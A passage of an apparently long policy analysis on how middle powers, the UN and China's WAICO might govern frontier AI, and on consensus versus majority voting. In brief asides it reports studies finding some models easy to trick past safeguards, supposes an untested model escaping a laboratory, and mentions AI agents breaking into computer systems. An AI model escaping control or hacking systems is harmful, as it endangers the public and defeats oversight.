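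Even without retaliation, a Dutch embargo aimed at American AI would hurt ASML and its Asian customers before it hurt American developers. Most of the relevant customers are in Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix manufacture for American chip designers. ASML would lose sales immediately, but its customers' existing machines would keep running until they needed parts or servicing, so an embargo on new machines would take a long time to slow an American developer. The Netherlands has kept these machines out of China since 2019, at American urging, but it does not appear to have offered to withhold machines from anyone to obtain safety testing.

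High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. Because every new AI processor needs this memory, a halt in their exports would hurt American developers much sooner than a lithography embargo would. The only other large supplier, Micron, is American and could not quickly replace them.

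It would also be an extraordinary step for South Korea. Chips made up about a quarter of the country's exports in 2025, and it relies on American troops for protection against North Korea. The United States also has some control over this memory. In December 2024 it extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory bound for China, including memory that South Korean companies make with American technology. South Korea has since signed the San Francisco Declaration, and there is no public sign that it would use memory exports to demand safety rules.

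**Market access.** Like any government, a middle power can ban the sale of a product in its own country without anyone else's permission. The European Commission already has this power over frontier models but has not used it against a leading one. A ban would be expensive for European companies and hospitals that had built services on the model, and the better the model, the more they would lose. The United States might also respond with tariffs.

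If Canada, India, Japan, Britain and others imposed the same condition, a developer would find it harder to give up the market, and the US government would find it harder to single out one country for punishment. The signatories have not promised to do this in either declaration. It is still by far the most practical of the three levers, because a government can apply it to one unsafe model at a time, while a chip embargo would hurt careful and careless developers alike.

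### Leicht's objection and the scale of American spending

The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks both designs misread the position of middle powers. His doubts about the EU's AI Act and his preference for rules on how people use AI are part of this wider argument. According to Schwab and colleagues, he holds that using these countries' laws to restrain frontier development was always of marginal value and is now counterproductive. Foreign technology rules once worked partly because few politicians in Washington paid attention to them. Now the federal government considers control over American AI strategically necessary, and international agreements cannot bind it. Leicht also considers the urge to build sovereign AI a miscalibrated reflex that would leave these countries on a "permanent periphery".

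Spending figures support him on joint development. Abecassis and colleagues cite expectations that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and the largest of them have planned far more since. The EU has committed a little over €20 billion to its new AI computing facilities, spread over several years. Abecassis and colleagues also use figures from the research group Epoch AI for October 2025. The six G7 countries other than the United States together had computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the American total of 1,079,000.

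The authors answer that a partnership does not need to match American spending. The Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral built models that were not far behind the frontier for much less money. Five planned European gigafactories, with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, would multiply the computing power available. Even a partnership that never reached the frontier would train specialists, collect useful data and give its members more weight in negotiations.

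This argument is a fair defence of spending some public money on shared computing, but it gives weaker support to the larger promise of independence. Members would gain independence only with a model good enough to replace American ones, and the paper concedes that a model merely close to the frontier would leave them exposed. The plan also assumes continued access to advanced chips, most of which American companies sell, so the US government could slow the project by refusing export licences. International science projects have also been slow. The seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France that the paper cites as a precedent, signed their agreement in 2006 and now plan to begin research operations in 2034.

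Leicht's objection is less convincing against common standards. A coalition would not need to bind the American government if it could set conditions for companies that sell in its members' markets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although their government did not, so at least some developers see an advantage in rules that middle powers help to write. Leicht's advice to regulate use would also do little about a model that causes harm during testing, before anyone in a middle power has used it.

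### The rules that middle powers have adopted

A standards coalition depends on what its members are willing to put into law. The best evidence on this is a study of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues, published as a working paper in August 2026. Five researchers searched official texts in June and July, using AI systems to help extract the provisions, and recorded both what was present and what was absent. They left out defence and national security, where many rules are secret. Their sample included Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea, Taiwan, the EU and some EU members.

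Eleven of the jurisdictions had at least one provision in each of the study's four areas (testing, risk assessment, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only five had more than one in each. Few of the provisions were in binding law, and three quarters of the binding texts did not define general-purpose AI. Precise definitions appeared mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where errors have few consequences.

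The prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to cover what a person does with AI as what a model can do. A law on use might punish someone for producing sexual images of children with AI, while a law on capabilities might forbid the sale of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Both are useful, but laws on use usually apply only after someone has misused the system, which is too late to prevent a pandemic.

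Almost none of the official bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their results. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that developers choose to share and can report its findings to the company and the government, but it cannot stop a release. Four in five of the institutions responsible for general-purpose AI had mandates that predated the technology, so a financial or consumer regulator may supervise banks and shops that use a model without dealing with its developer.

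Six of the non-EU countries whose leaders signed the September call at its launch (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) were in the sample. At the end of July, none of the six legally required developers to evaluate their models, but seven weeks later their leaders asked for mandatory testing. Leicht could reasonably take this as evidence that middle powers prefer declarations to enforcement, although some of them are still drafting laws. Schwab and colleagues say Kenya and Nigeria are working on some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample.

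The study also gives a reason not to wait for a larger agreement. Across its sample, it found no duty to report near misses, no way to combine small incidents that together might reveal a larger problem, and no procedure for escalating a case because the harm would be irreversible. Any of these governments could write such rules into its own law now, and a developer that already reports serious incidents to Brussels would have little difficulty sending a similar report to Ottawa or Nairobi.

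## The case for open membership: the United Nations and China's new organisation

Twenty-nine states have signed the September call for control of frontier models, and the other 164 members of the United Nations have not. The signatories asked UN members to explore a new institution, and supporters of open membership would start with that request. Their argument is about legitimacy, meaning whether people living under a rule have good reason to accept it. A country with no AI company still has hospitals that a cyberattack can shut down and workers whose jobs a model can do, so supporters think its government should take part before the wording is settled.

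Most governments have had little chance to take part in international AI governance. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN secretary-general looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none.

These critics aren't satisfied by Naím's answer that outsiders can join a small group's deal later, because latecomers accept terms that suit the founders. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between the legitimacy a decision gains when people have a say in it and the legitimacy it gains by working well. Small groups rely mainly on the second kind. Supporters of open membership reply that nobody can yet show which rules for frontier AI work, so having a say matters more.

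Supporters of open membership also worry about rival systems. If Washington's partners adopt one set of tests and Beijing's another, a country that uses both American and Chinese models has to deal with both sets. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Guangming Daily, argues that developing countries are badly under-represented and governance is fragmented, and it blames "small circles" for making matters worse. The complaint about representation is strong, but where a government censors its critics, its signature is poor evidence of what its citizens would accept.

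### One central body or many

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the trade-offs in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of trade, environmental and other international bodies. They see two main advantages in a central body. It has more political weight than any one of a dozen small bodies, and taking part requires fewer resources, which matters to a foreign ministry with two officials for all technology subjects.

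The main disadvantage of a central body is that it can be slow and hard to reform. In 1947 about 20 countries needed eight months to complete the first round of talks under the world's main trade agreement. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 with a much wider agenda, took 91 months and ended with more than 120 participants. A poor design can also last for decades, as the permanent seats on the UN Security Council have since 1945. A central body is also at risk of capture, because a company or government that wants to bend the rules has only one secretariat to win over.

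As with Nordhaus's climate club, the more members a central body wants, the less it can usually ask of them.

When there are many bodies, governments can choose the one that suits their interests, a practice known as forum shopping. In the 1980s rich countries moved talks on patents and copyright from a UN agency, where developing countries were the majority, to trade negotiations, where rich countries could offer or withhold access to their markets. Forum shopping can also help when a negotiation stalls. When disarmament talks that worked by consensus failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere. They agreed on a treaty the following year, though the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

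Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, and it has. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have all signed both the September call and the agreement founding China's new organisation.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

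The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, without a vote. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. The secretary-general proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country. They write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, but may not prescribe policy. Governments negotiate the wording of the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, but they do not do this for the AI panel's summary, so no government can strike out a finding it dislikes.

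The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss civilian AI. It takes no decisions. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The United States has been the main opponent. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel went ahead because the Assembly can decide by majority. But losing the vote did the United States no harm, since neither body can require anything of an American company.

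The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. As planned, its co-chairs wrote a summary, and governments did not negotiate a text. The second is due in New York in 2027. Afterwards, the co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the UN's Global Digital Compact.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, is scathing about the UN's work. He finds little of substance in it, doesn't see how it could lead to binding rules and notes that nobody is discussing a treaty. His judgement on rules is fair, but he undervalues the panel. Most governments have no testing institute of their own, and without the panel they would have to rely on what developers or the two leading powers tell them.

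The UN may do more on access. According to a machine-written summary by Caixin Global, António Guterres, the secretary-general, said in Shanghai in July that more than 20 countries had joined a UN network for building AI skills and that the UN would soon propose a development fund for AI. He also asked for affordable computing power and for model-testing standards that countries would mutually recognise.

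### The founding agreement of WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. No country publicly announced that it would join until the signing ceremony a year later, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Of the nine countries that signed after the ceremony, eight did so on 30 and 31 July, the Chinese broadcaster CCTV reported.

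Magliveras goes through the founding agreement article by article. WAICO will have only two organs, a secretariat and a council of member states that makes the decisions. The council meets in plenary session once a year and elects a chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It must also approve applications to join. A member can leave after giving at least a year's notice.

If consensus fails, a decision needs the support of two thirds of the members present and voting, and China has no veto. A meeting is valid if two thirds of the members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them, fewer than half the full membership, could carry a decision against the other eight.

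Three ratifications are enough to bring the agreement into force, so WAICO could start work long before most of its founders have joined. Magliveras is right that two governments could then take the first decisions for an organisation that aims to represent the world. Those decisions might include the financial rules and the scale of contributions, both of which the council settles. He also warns that with three members a single vote could carry a decision, but this seems to be a slip, since two thirds of a two-member quorum rounds up to two.

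Members will pay according to a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, with some allowance for poorer countries. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects, and its council may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided the money doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. Poor members may welcome outside money because it keeps fees low, but accepting it would also let a large AI developer help fund a body that coordinates technical standards.

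The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, reprinted in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), commits WAICO to respect "the sovereignty of countries and the diversity of civilizations", which is reassuring to any government. The functions Magliveras lists include matching suppliers with customers, training, open-source development and aligning national strategies, rules and standards. None would let WAICO test a model or enter a laboratory. Addressing AI's risks is one of WAICO's four purposes. The more specific language on frontier models is in the conference statement, which calls for leading companies to proceed prudently and build in safeguards but does not bind WAICO's members.

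### Why governments joined or stayed out

Access to technology seems to have been the main attraction. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global's summary. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, and cooperation centres with ASEAN, the African Union and other groups.

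The training offer is modest. Even if all 5,000 places went to the 37 founders other than China, each would get about 27 a year. For a ministry with no AI specialists, 27 trained officials would still be a gain, and neither Pax Silica nor the Paris declaration offers as much.

Washington's rapid changes on access to Anthropic's models may also have made Beijing look like the steadier supplier to other governments, according to Veronika Blablová, one of three analysts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). But on the present evidence, she thinks WAICO mostly brings together projects that China was already running with individual countries. China's own account partly supports this view. Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, reported that after the ratification in November, the foreign ministry said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation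 and building skills in developing countries.

Joining also commits a signatory to little. It keeps its own laws, accepts no inspections and can sign other texts. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members, for example, have signed while belonging to a regional project of their own.

Magliveras thinks the EU will never be interested in WAICO because it already has binding rules, and that WAICO's promoters were not counting on Western states. Human-rights groups have a stronger objection. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, told CEIAS that China's idea of multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", under which each state controls its own internet and AI without answering to human-rights law. He thinks WAICO could make this seem normal, and that its members would then promote that view in more influential bodies.

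### A universal body led by one power

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European standards project in China, cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's land and people. Based on current population figures, they have closer to 40 per cent of the world's people, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of that share. The signatories do not include India, Nigeria or any member of the G7 or the EU.

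A body launched by one country can become universal. Germany led the effort to create the Universal Postal Union, which 22 states founded in 1874 and which now has 192 members. But the postal union put its headquarters in neutral Switzerland, and its founders included most of the large postal services of the time. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, the largest city of its sponsor, China, and is opposed by the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

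China's lack of a veto is a formal safeguard, but it would be less useful if the other members depended on China for models, training and money, since few would vote against their supplier. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through WAICO's documents. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to CEIAS's collection, writes that Chinese developers release capable open models, which helps make them the default in countries where price matters most. She doubts that the strategy is profitable, because a company cannot charge much for a model that its customers can download.

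Open models limit China's leverage, because China cannot switch off a copy running on a Kenyan server. They also make safety standards more important. Blablová notes studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones, and thinks WAICO could do some good if it encouraged stricter testing. One early sign of WAICO's independence would be if it published the results of a common test that Chinese models sometimes failed.

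American leadership raises the same problem in Pax Silica, but Pax Silica does not claim to speak for everyone. WAICO's claim to legitimacy is weaker if it becomes one side's forum. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards. There will not be much evidence either way until the council has met and members have disagreed with China.

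### UNCTAD and the veto

Supporters of universal bodies see the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which first met in Geneva in 1964, as a hopeful precedent. Developing countries regarded the existing trade agreement as a club for rich countries. They formed the Group of 77 at the conference, which gave them enough votes to pass any proposal they wanted. But rich countries could ignore the results, and the United States voted against several of the conference's principles.

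The General Assembly therefore gave UNCTAD a conciliation procedure. A small number of states could ask to delay a vote on a proposal that affected some members' economic interests while representatives looked for a text all sides could support. In practice, members negotiated in blocs and settled most questions by consensus. A country such as Ghana could not have bargained alone with the United States, but it could do so as part of a group whose agreement the Americans needed.

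The best-known result came in 1968, when UNCTAD's members agreed on a system of lower tariffs for goods from developing countries, which did not have to lower their own in return. This changed trade policy, although each rich country still chose which goods and countries would benefit.

Consensus only partly explains developing countries' gains. They already had equal votes, and the search for consensus protected the rich minority at least as much as it protected them. Their gains came from negotiating as one bloc. Countries that import AI have not negotiated this way so far, and belonging to competing coalitions may make it harder.

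Critics reply that requiring consensus among all states gives each one a veto, so one developing country can block the plans of others. At the World Trade Organization, for example, more than 120 members, most of them developing countries, want to add an agreement that would make foreign investment easier. It would bind only the members that join it, but the organisation's rules require consensus to add it. India repeatedly blocked the decision between March 2024 and February 2025, and was later joined by South Africa and Türkiye, according to Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*. The same three countries and a few others also blocked an agreement on electronic commerce that 66 members had requested.

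India and South Africa argue that such deals let a large group get around the consensus that protects everyone else. That is a serious concern for a country that expects to be in the minority. But the veto left the countries that wanted the investment agreement unable to go ahead inside the organisation, despite their equal standing.

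## Whether agreement by all weakens what is agreed

Requiring consensus can block an agreement, as when India's objections stopped an investment agreement at the World Trade Organization. Critics think it more often produces a weak one, because negotiators cut whatever the most reluctant member refuses to accept. ASEAN and the G7, which decide by consensus, have not required any developer to test a model, while the European Union, which passes most laws by qualified majority, has. This is consistent with the critics' view, but these bodies differ in too many other ways to tell whether the voting rule is the cause.

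### Two costs of a decision rule

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the standard theory of how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act.

Any decision rule imposes two costs on a member. One, called the external cost, is the harm the member expects from decisions that others take against its wishes. For example, if every resident could order repairs to his own street at the town's expense, the town would pay for far too many repairs. The external cost falls as the rule requires more members to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity, because each member can then block anything that would hurt it.

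The other is the cost of reaching a decision, which includes the value of bargains that never happen. This cost rises slowly at first as more members must agree, because if one possible partner demands too much, the others can turn to someone else. Near unanimity they have no alternative, so each member can withhold its consent and hold out for most of the gains. Buchanan and Tullock thought the cost of bargaining might approach infinity in a large group.

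Suppose that K of the N members must agree. If C(K) is the external cost and D(K) is the cost of deciding, the best rule is the K that minimizes C(K) + D(K). The best K depends on the subject. When a bad decision could ruin a member, C stays high until K is close to N, so a sensible member insists on near-unanimity. One example is a town that needs the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it lets an owner change how he uses his land. For fire safety or mosquito control, a smaller majority gives a lower total cost.

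EU governments drew a similar line when they kept national security out of the AI Act.

The theory fits states less well than townspeople in one respect, because unanimity protects a member only from the group's decisions. If one government vetoes a testing rule and an untested model then escapes from a laboratory on its territory, that government has avoided the rule, but everyone else is exposed to the escaped model.

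### Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme

In a 1980 study of fishing in the north-east Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal argued that when an agreement needs the consent of everyone who matters, governments will get only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz (2006) set out the assumptions behind this "law" in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*. They are that the decision needs everyone's consent, that each state cares only about its own gains, and that governments don't trade their support for something else. Underdal later added that only indispensable states have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took effect without the United States.

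An invented example shows how much the decision rule could matter. Five states are negotiating how strictly to test AI models, on a scale from 0 (no requirement) to 10. Their preferred levels are 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Each accepts any level closer to its preferred one than 0 is. The first state accepts anything below 2, because 2 is as far from 1 as 0 is. The second accepts anything below 8, and the third anything below 10. The last two accept any level above 0.

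| Decision rule | Strictness possible | States covered |
|---|---|---|
| All five must accept | Below 2 | Five |
| Four of the five must accept | Below 8 | Five |
| Opt-in text | For example, 5 | Four |

Under unanimity, four states that want a fairly strict rule get a very weak one because of the fifth. If four votes out of five are enough, they can go almost as far as 8, though they don't have to. If a simple majority could choose freely between rival drafts, the most likely result would be 5, the level the middle state prefers, because a majority would vote against any move away from it.

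The opt-in text gives four states a rule of 5 and leaves the reluctant one free, but it can achieve less than a weaker rule that binds all five. Suppose the reluctant state has 75 per cent of the computing power, roughly the American share, and makes no rule of its own. Averaged over all computing power, the opt-in text then achieves 1.25 (a quarter of 5), while a unanimous rule of 1.9 achieves 1.9 because it covers everything. With these numbers, the unanimous rule does better whenever the state that stays out has more than 62 per cent of the computing power. Real safety rules do not average so neatly, because a single untested model can do great damage, which is also a reason to worry about states that stay out.

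### The chance that everyone accepts

Unanimity is harder to reach in a larger group, even if no member is especially reluctant. Suppose each state has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of members. The table gives the result for groups the size of the G7, ASEAN and the EU. The last column uses a looser rule from the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency, which treats consensus as achieved if no more than two members object.

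| Members | All accept | No more than two object |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48% | 97% |
| 11 | 31% | 91% |
| 27 | 6% | 48% |

Letting a decision pass despite two objections would almost triple the chance of agreement in a group of 11. But it would also remove the protection that makes membership attractive to a state that expects to be one of the two objectors.

The calculation underestimates how often real negotiations reach agreement. On the same assumptions, the UN's 193 members would all accept a text about once in 700 million attempts, yet the General Assembly created its two AI bodies without a vote. Governments do not decide independently. Many follow a regional bloc or a powerful ally, and a small state rarely wants to be the only one to object. Drafters also change the text until the objections stop. These changes make agreement far more likely, but Underdal expected them to weaken the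 text.

### Payments, linked deals and the order of votes

Governments can also win a reluctant state's consent by compensating it. In the five-state example, moving from a rule of 2 to a rule of 5 takes the first state three steps further from what it wants. It brings the second state one step closer and each of the other three states three steps closer. If a step is worth the same to every state, the four gain ten steps in total, so they could compensate the first state for its loss of three and still be seven steps better off. They might offer money, technology or a concession on another subject.

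An offer made to win a state's agreement has to be worth something to that state. A few training places and some computing time might persuade a poor country to accept a testing rule, but it is hard to think what a coalition of middle powers could offer the United States.

When payment doesn't win over a reluctant government, pressure sometimes does. In the 1980s the European Community needed unanimity to limit pollution from large power stations, and Britain wanted the weakest limits. Hovi and Sprinz describe how the other governments compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone. Britain then made concessions, and the directive passed. In the late 1980s, talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity because the reluctant group was too large to isolate. After the Community switched to majority voting, ministers agreed on an ambitious standard. This is unusually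 good evidence that the voting rule matters, since the members and the subject stayed the same, although Hovi and Sprinz caution that other factors contributed.

The order in which members consider proposals can matter too. All five states in the example would accept either 1 or 1.9 if the alternative were no rule. If the chair proposes 1.9 first, the least ambitious state can veto it, knowing that the others will then settle for 1. If the chair proposes 1 first, one of the others can veto it and wait for 1.9. Neither order produces a strict rule, but the difference in outcome shows why governments care who holds the chair.

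A veto can also protect a strict rule that already exists. At the EU's treaty negotiations in 1996 and 1997, Britain and several other governments wanted to limit the powers of the Union's Court of Justice, but they needed unanimity to change the treaties and did not get it. By contrast, the Union could postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by majority vote. If every government had needed to agree, a single government that preferred the original deadline could have kept it.

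This protection has a drawback when technology changes quickly. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf warned in 1988 that under unanimity, a single member satisfied with a policy can preserve it after it has stopped working. For example, a duty that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power might miss dangerous models once developers learn to train them with less. A government whose companies benefited from the outdated threshold could refuse to lower it.

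### Consensus when a vote is possible

Ministers in the Council of the EU have often agreed unanimously even when they could have decided by majority, which suggests that agreement by all may not always weaken the result. The Council can decide by qualified majority on about 80 per cent of its legislative work (Council of the EU, *Voting system*). Yet more than 70 per cent of its decisions between 2020 and 2022 were unanimous, according to *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*, an analysis by the Brussels consultancy EUmatrix. The share has since fallen below 60 per cent. EUmatrix's later review, *EU Council* (2026), identifies Hungary as the main dissenter.

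Governments similarly rely on unanimity or consensus under environmental treaties more often than the formal rules require. In a database that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus made up 47 per cent of the formal decision rules but 79 per cent of the rules that governments used in practice. Qualified majorities made up 22 per cent of the formal rules but only 8 per cent of those used in practice.

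These figures are weaker evidence for consensus than they look, because the possibility of a vote affects how ministers negotiate. Lockwood Payton, a political scientist who studies voting rules, calls this bargaining in "the shadow of the vote". France's eventual support for the AI Act, for example, looks in the record like simple agreement.

Voting records also omit most of the bargaining. The EU Council Monitor, which Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues describe in *Documentation European Union Council Monitor*, covers votes that the Council has published since 2010, mainly final votes on laws. It treats a vote as consensual if no state votes against, even if some abstain. Such data look the same whether ministers removed most of the substance from a law before the vote or everyone liked it from the start.

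Consensus can hide unequal power. At the International Monetary Fund, where richer members have more votes, the chair of the executive board usually identifies a consensus without counting votes. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) explains that a consensus there means the position has the support of directors with enough votes to approve it.

Members formally had an equal say in world trade talks, but Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, found that the United States and the European Community dominated the agenda. He argues that states began rounds of talks by bargaining under the formal rules, but that the powerful ones used their economic weight to conclude them. Seeking consensus helped the powerful states learn what the others would accept.

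The end of the Uruguay Round in 1994 is the clearest case. Many developing countries disliked parts of the final package, especially its rules on patents. But the United States and the European Community planned to leave the old trade agreement and join the new one, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed trading rights in the two largest markets. As a result, every participant formally accepted a demanding treaty, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Underdal's law.

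A veto is therefore more useful to some members than to others, even when every member has one. Ehlermann and Ehring (2005) argue in *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* that WTO members differ in their ability to keep up a veto. They also think consensus favours the status quo, but they would keep consensus and make the possibility of a vote more visible.

Steinberg's findings are less encouraging for AI than they might seem. In the trade talks, the most powerful participants wanted stricter rules and could penalize holdouts, but on binding international rules for frontier AI, the United States is a holdout. It had no vote on the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it helped to weaken the text because the Europeans' wish to include the United States had much the same effect as a veto.

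### Voting rules across hundreds of organisations

Larger datasets help to show whether these cases are typical. Blake and Payton recorded the original voting rules of 266 international organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 44 per cent used some form of equal majority voting, 35 per cent used unanimity or consensus, and 18 per cent gave some members more votes than others. Most of the rest specified no rule when they were founded. Blake and Payton count consensus as a form of unanimity, so their data cannot show whether letting members stay silent makes agreement easier.

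In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an organisation with about five founding members has a 50 per cent chance of requiring unanimity. With 15 founders the chance falls to about 25 per cent, and above 40 it is close to zero. WAICO fits this pattern, with 38 founding signatories and a two-thirds vote to fall back on. In the same model, dealing with international security raises the chance of a unanimity rule by 48 percentage points. If governments come to see frontier AI mainly as a security matter, they will probably demand more vetoes.

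States choose unanimity for subjects on which they are least willing to give way, and they might produce cautious texts on those subjects under any rule. Some of the weakness that critics attribute to consensus may therefore come from the subject, which complicates any comparison between bodies.

Sommerer and colleagues (2021) partly avoid this problem in *Decision-making in international organizations* by comparing organisations with their own past. They counted the decisions of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011 and measured how fast each one's output grew. Organisations that relied more on majority voting increased their output faster over the long term, but the short-term measure showed no clear effect.

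The study supports the claim that vetoes cause gridlock but does not directly test whether they weaken the agreed texts. It counts decisions without scoring their strictness, so a ban on a dangerous product counts the same as an expression of concern. An organisation could therefore count as more productive by passing a larger number of vague resolutions.

### Three declarations on AI

International declarations on AI give a rough idea of how content affects support. The first major one came from the AI safety summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed it, as did the EU. Natorski quotes its warning that general-purpose AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories agreed to study the risks together and develop policies to deal with them, but they accepted that national approaches might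 differ and did not promise to require any particular test.

About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, endorsed the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 (separate from the Paris declaration of November 2026), but the United States and Britain declined to. The statement called for AI that is inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy, and imposed no duties on developers.

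A year later, Spain hosted a summit on military AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, Asia Financial reports, and the United States and China were not among them. The declaration's 20 principles were more concrete. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Signatories also agreed to share information about how they oversee such systems, but only where this was "consistent with national security".

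| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Warns of severe risks; promises joint research |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Declined | Signed | Broad principles for inclusive and sustainable AI |
| Military AI summit, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries attending | Declined | Declined | 20 principles on responsibility, command and testing |

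The military declaration fits Underdal's account best. About 60 states had endorsed more modest texts at earlier military AI summits in 2023 and 2024. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though the text was not binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

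The Paris statement fits Underdal's reasoning badly. It was vague and no stricter than the Bletchley declaration, so the reluctant states should have signed it. Britain complained that it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Because Britain wanted more in the text and the United States worried about too much regulation, a single scale from weak to strict cannot describe their disagreement, and a vaguer text would not have resolved it.

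The change of US administration explains much of the difference between 2023 and 2025. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and endorsed both earlier military texts. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, declined to sign in Paris and again in Spain, but it has signed texts that suit its aims, such as the San Francisco Declaration.

It is harder to say how much American policy affected the other governments. Endorsements for a military text fell by about 25 between 2024 and 2026, and the United States accounts for only one of those. Several delegates told Reuters, in a report carried by Asia Financial, that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. But the text also became more concrete over the same period, and the totals don't show how much each change contributed. China had already declined to endorse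 the 2024 text while President Biden was in office, which suggests that American policy was not the only reason governments held back.

Governments could choose whether to endorse each text, so none of these changes came from a new decision rule. The declarations show how content and politics affect support, but not how a different rule would have changed their content. The military text shows one advantage of opting in. If all 85 governments had needed to agree, the United States or China could have blocked the 20 principles, leaving the 35 states that signed without a text. But the text was not strict even without a veto, because the willing governments kept an exception for national security. The leaders who called for mandatory testing in September 2026 went further, again without the United States or China.

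### A comparison that would settle the question

A good test would change only the decision rule and keep the members, the subject and the first draft the same. The switch to majority voting on car emissions came close, but one case is not enough. WAICO and the African Union could provide more cases, since both seek consensus before they vote. If they published successive drafts, researchers could see which duties members dropped while seeking consensus and whether they restored any when a vote became likely. The comparison would still be biased, because the texts that reach a vote are probably the most disputed.

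A simulation could avoid that bias. Researchers could give groups of experienced officials the same draft rule on testing frontier models and the same instructions from their imaginary governments, then randomly assign each group to use consensus, a two-thirds vote or an opt-in text. Independent readers who did not know which rule each group had used would score the results for firm duties, deadlines and outside checks. They would also record how much of the world's computing power each text covered, so that a strict agreement among states without AI developers would not automatically count as a success. The officials would face less pressure than in real talks, so the researchers should repeat the exercise with the United States in favour of the rule and then against it. If changing the American position altered the texts more than changing the voting rule did, reformers should worry more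 about the American position than about vetoes.

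## Whether a shared threat brings states to agree

A government that resists strict rules under any voting system might accept them if it were frightened enough. In the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems, and by November more than 20 governments had signed texts on controlling frontier models. The break-ins may have contributed to those agreements, but a shared threat can also make agreement harder, because each government is tempted to let the others provide the protection they all want.

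### Alliances and free riders

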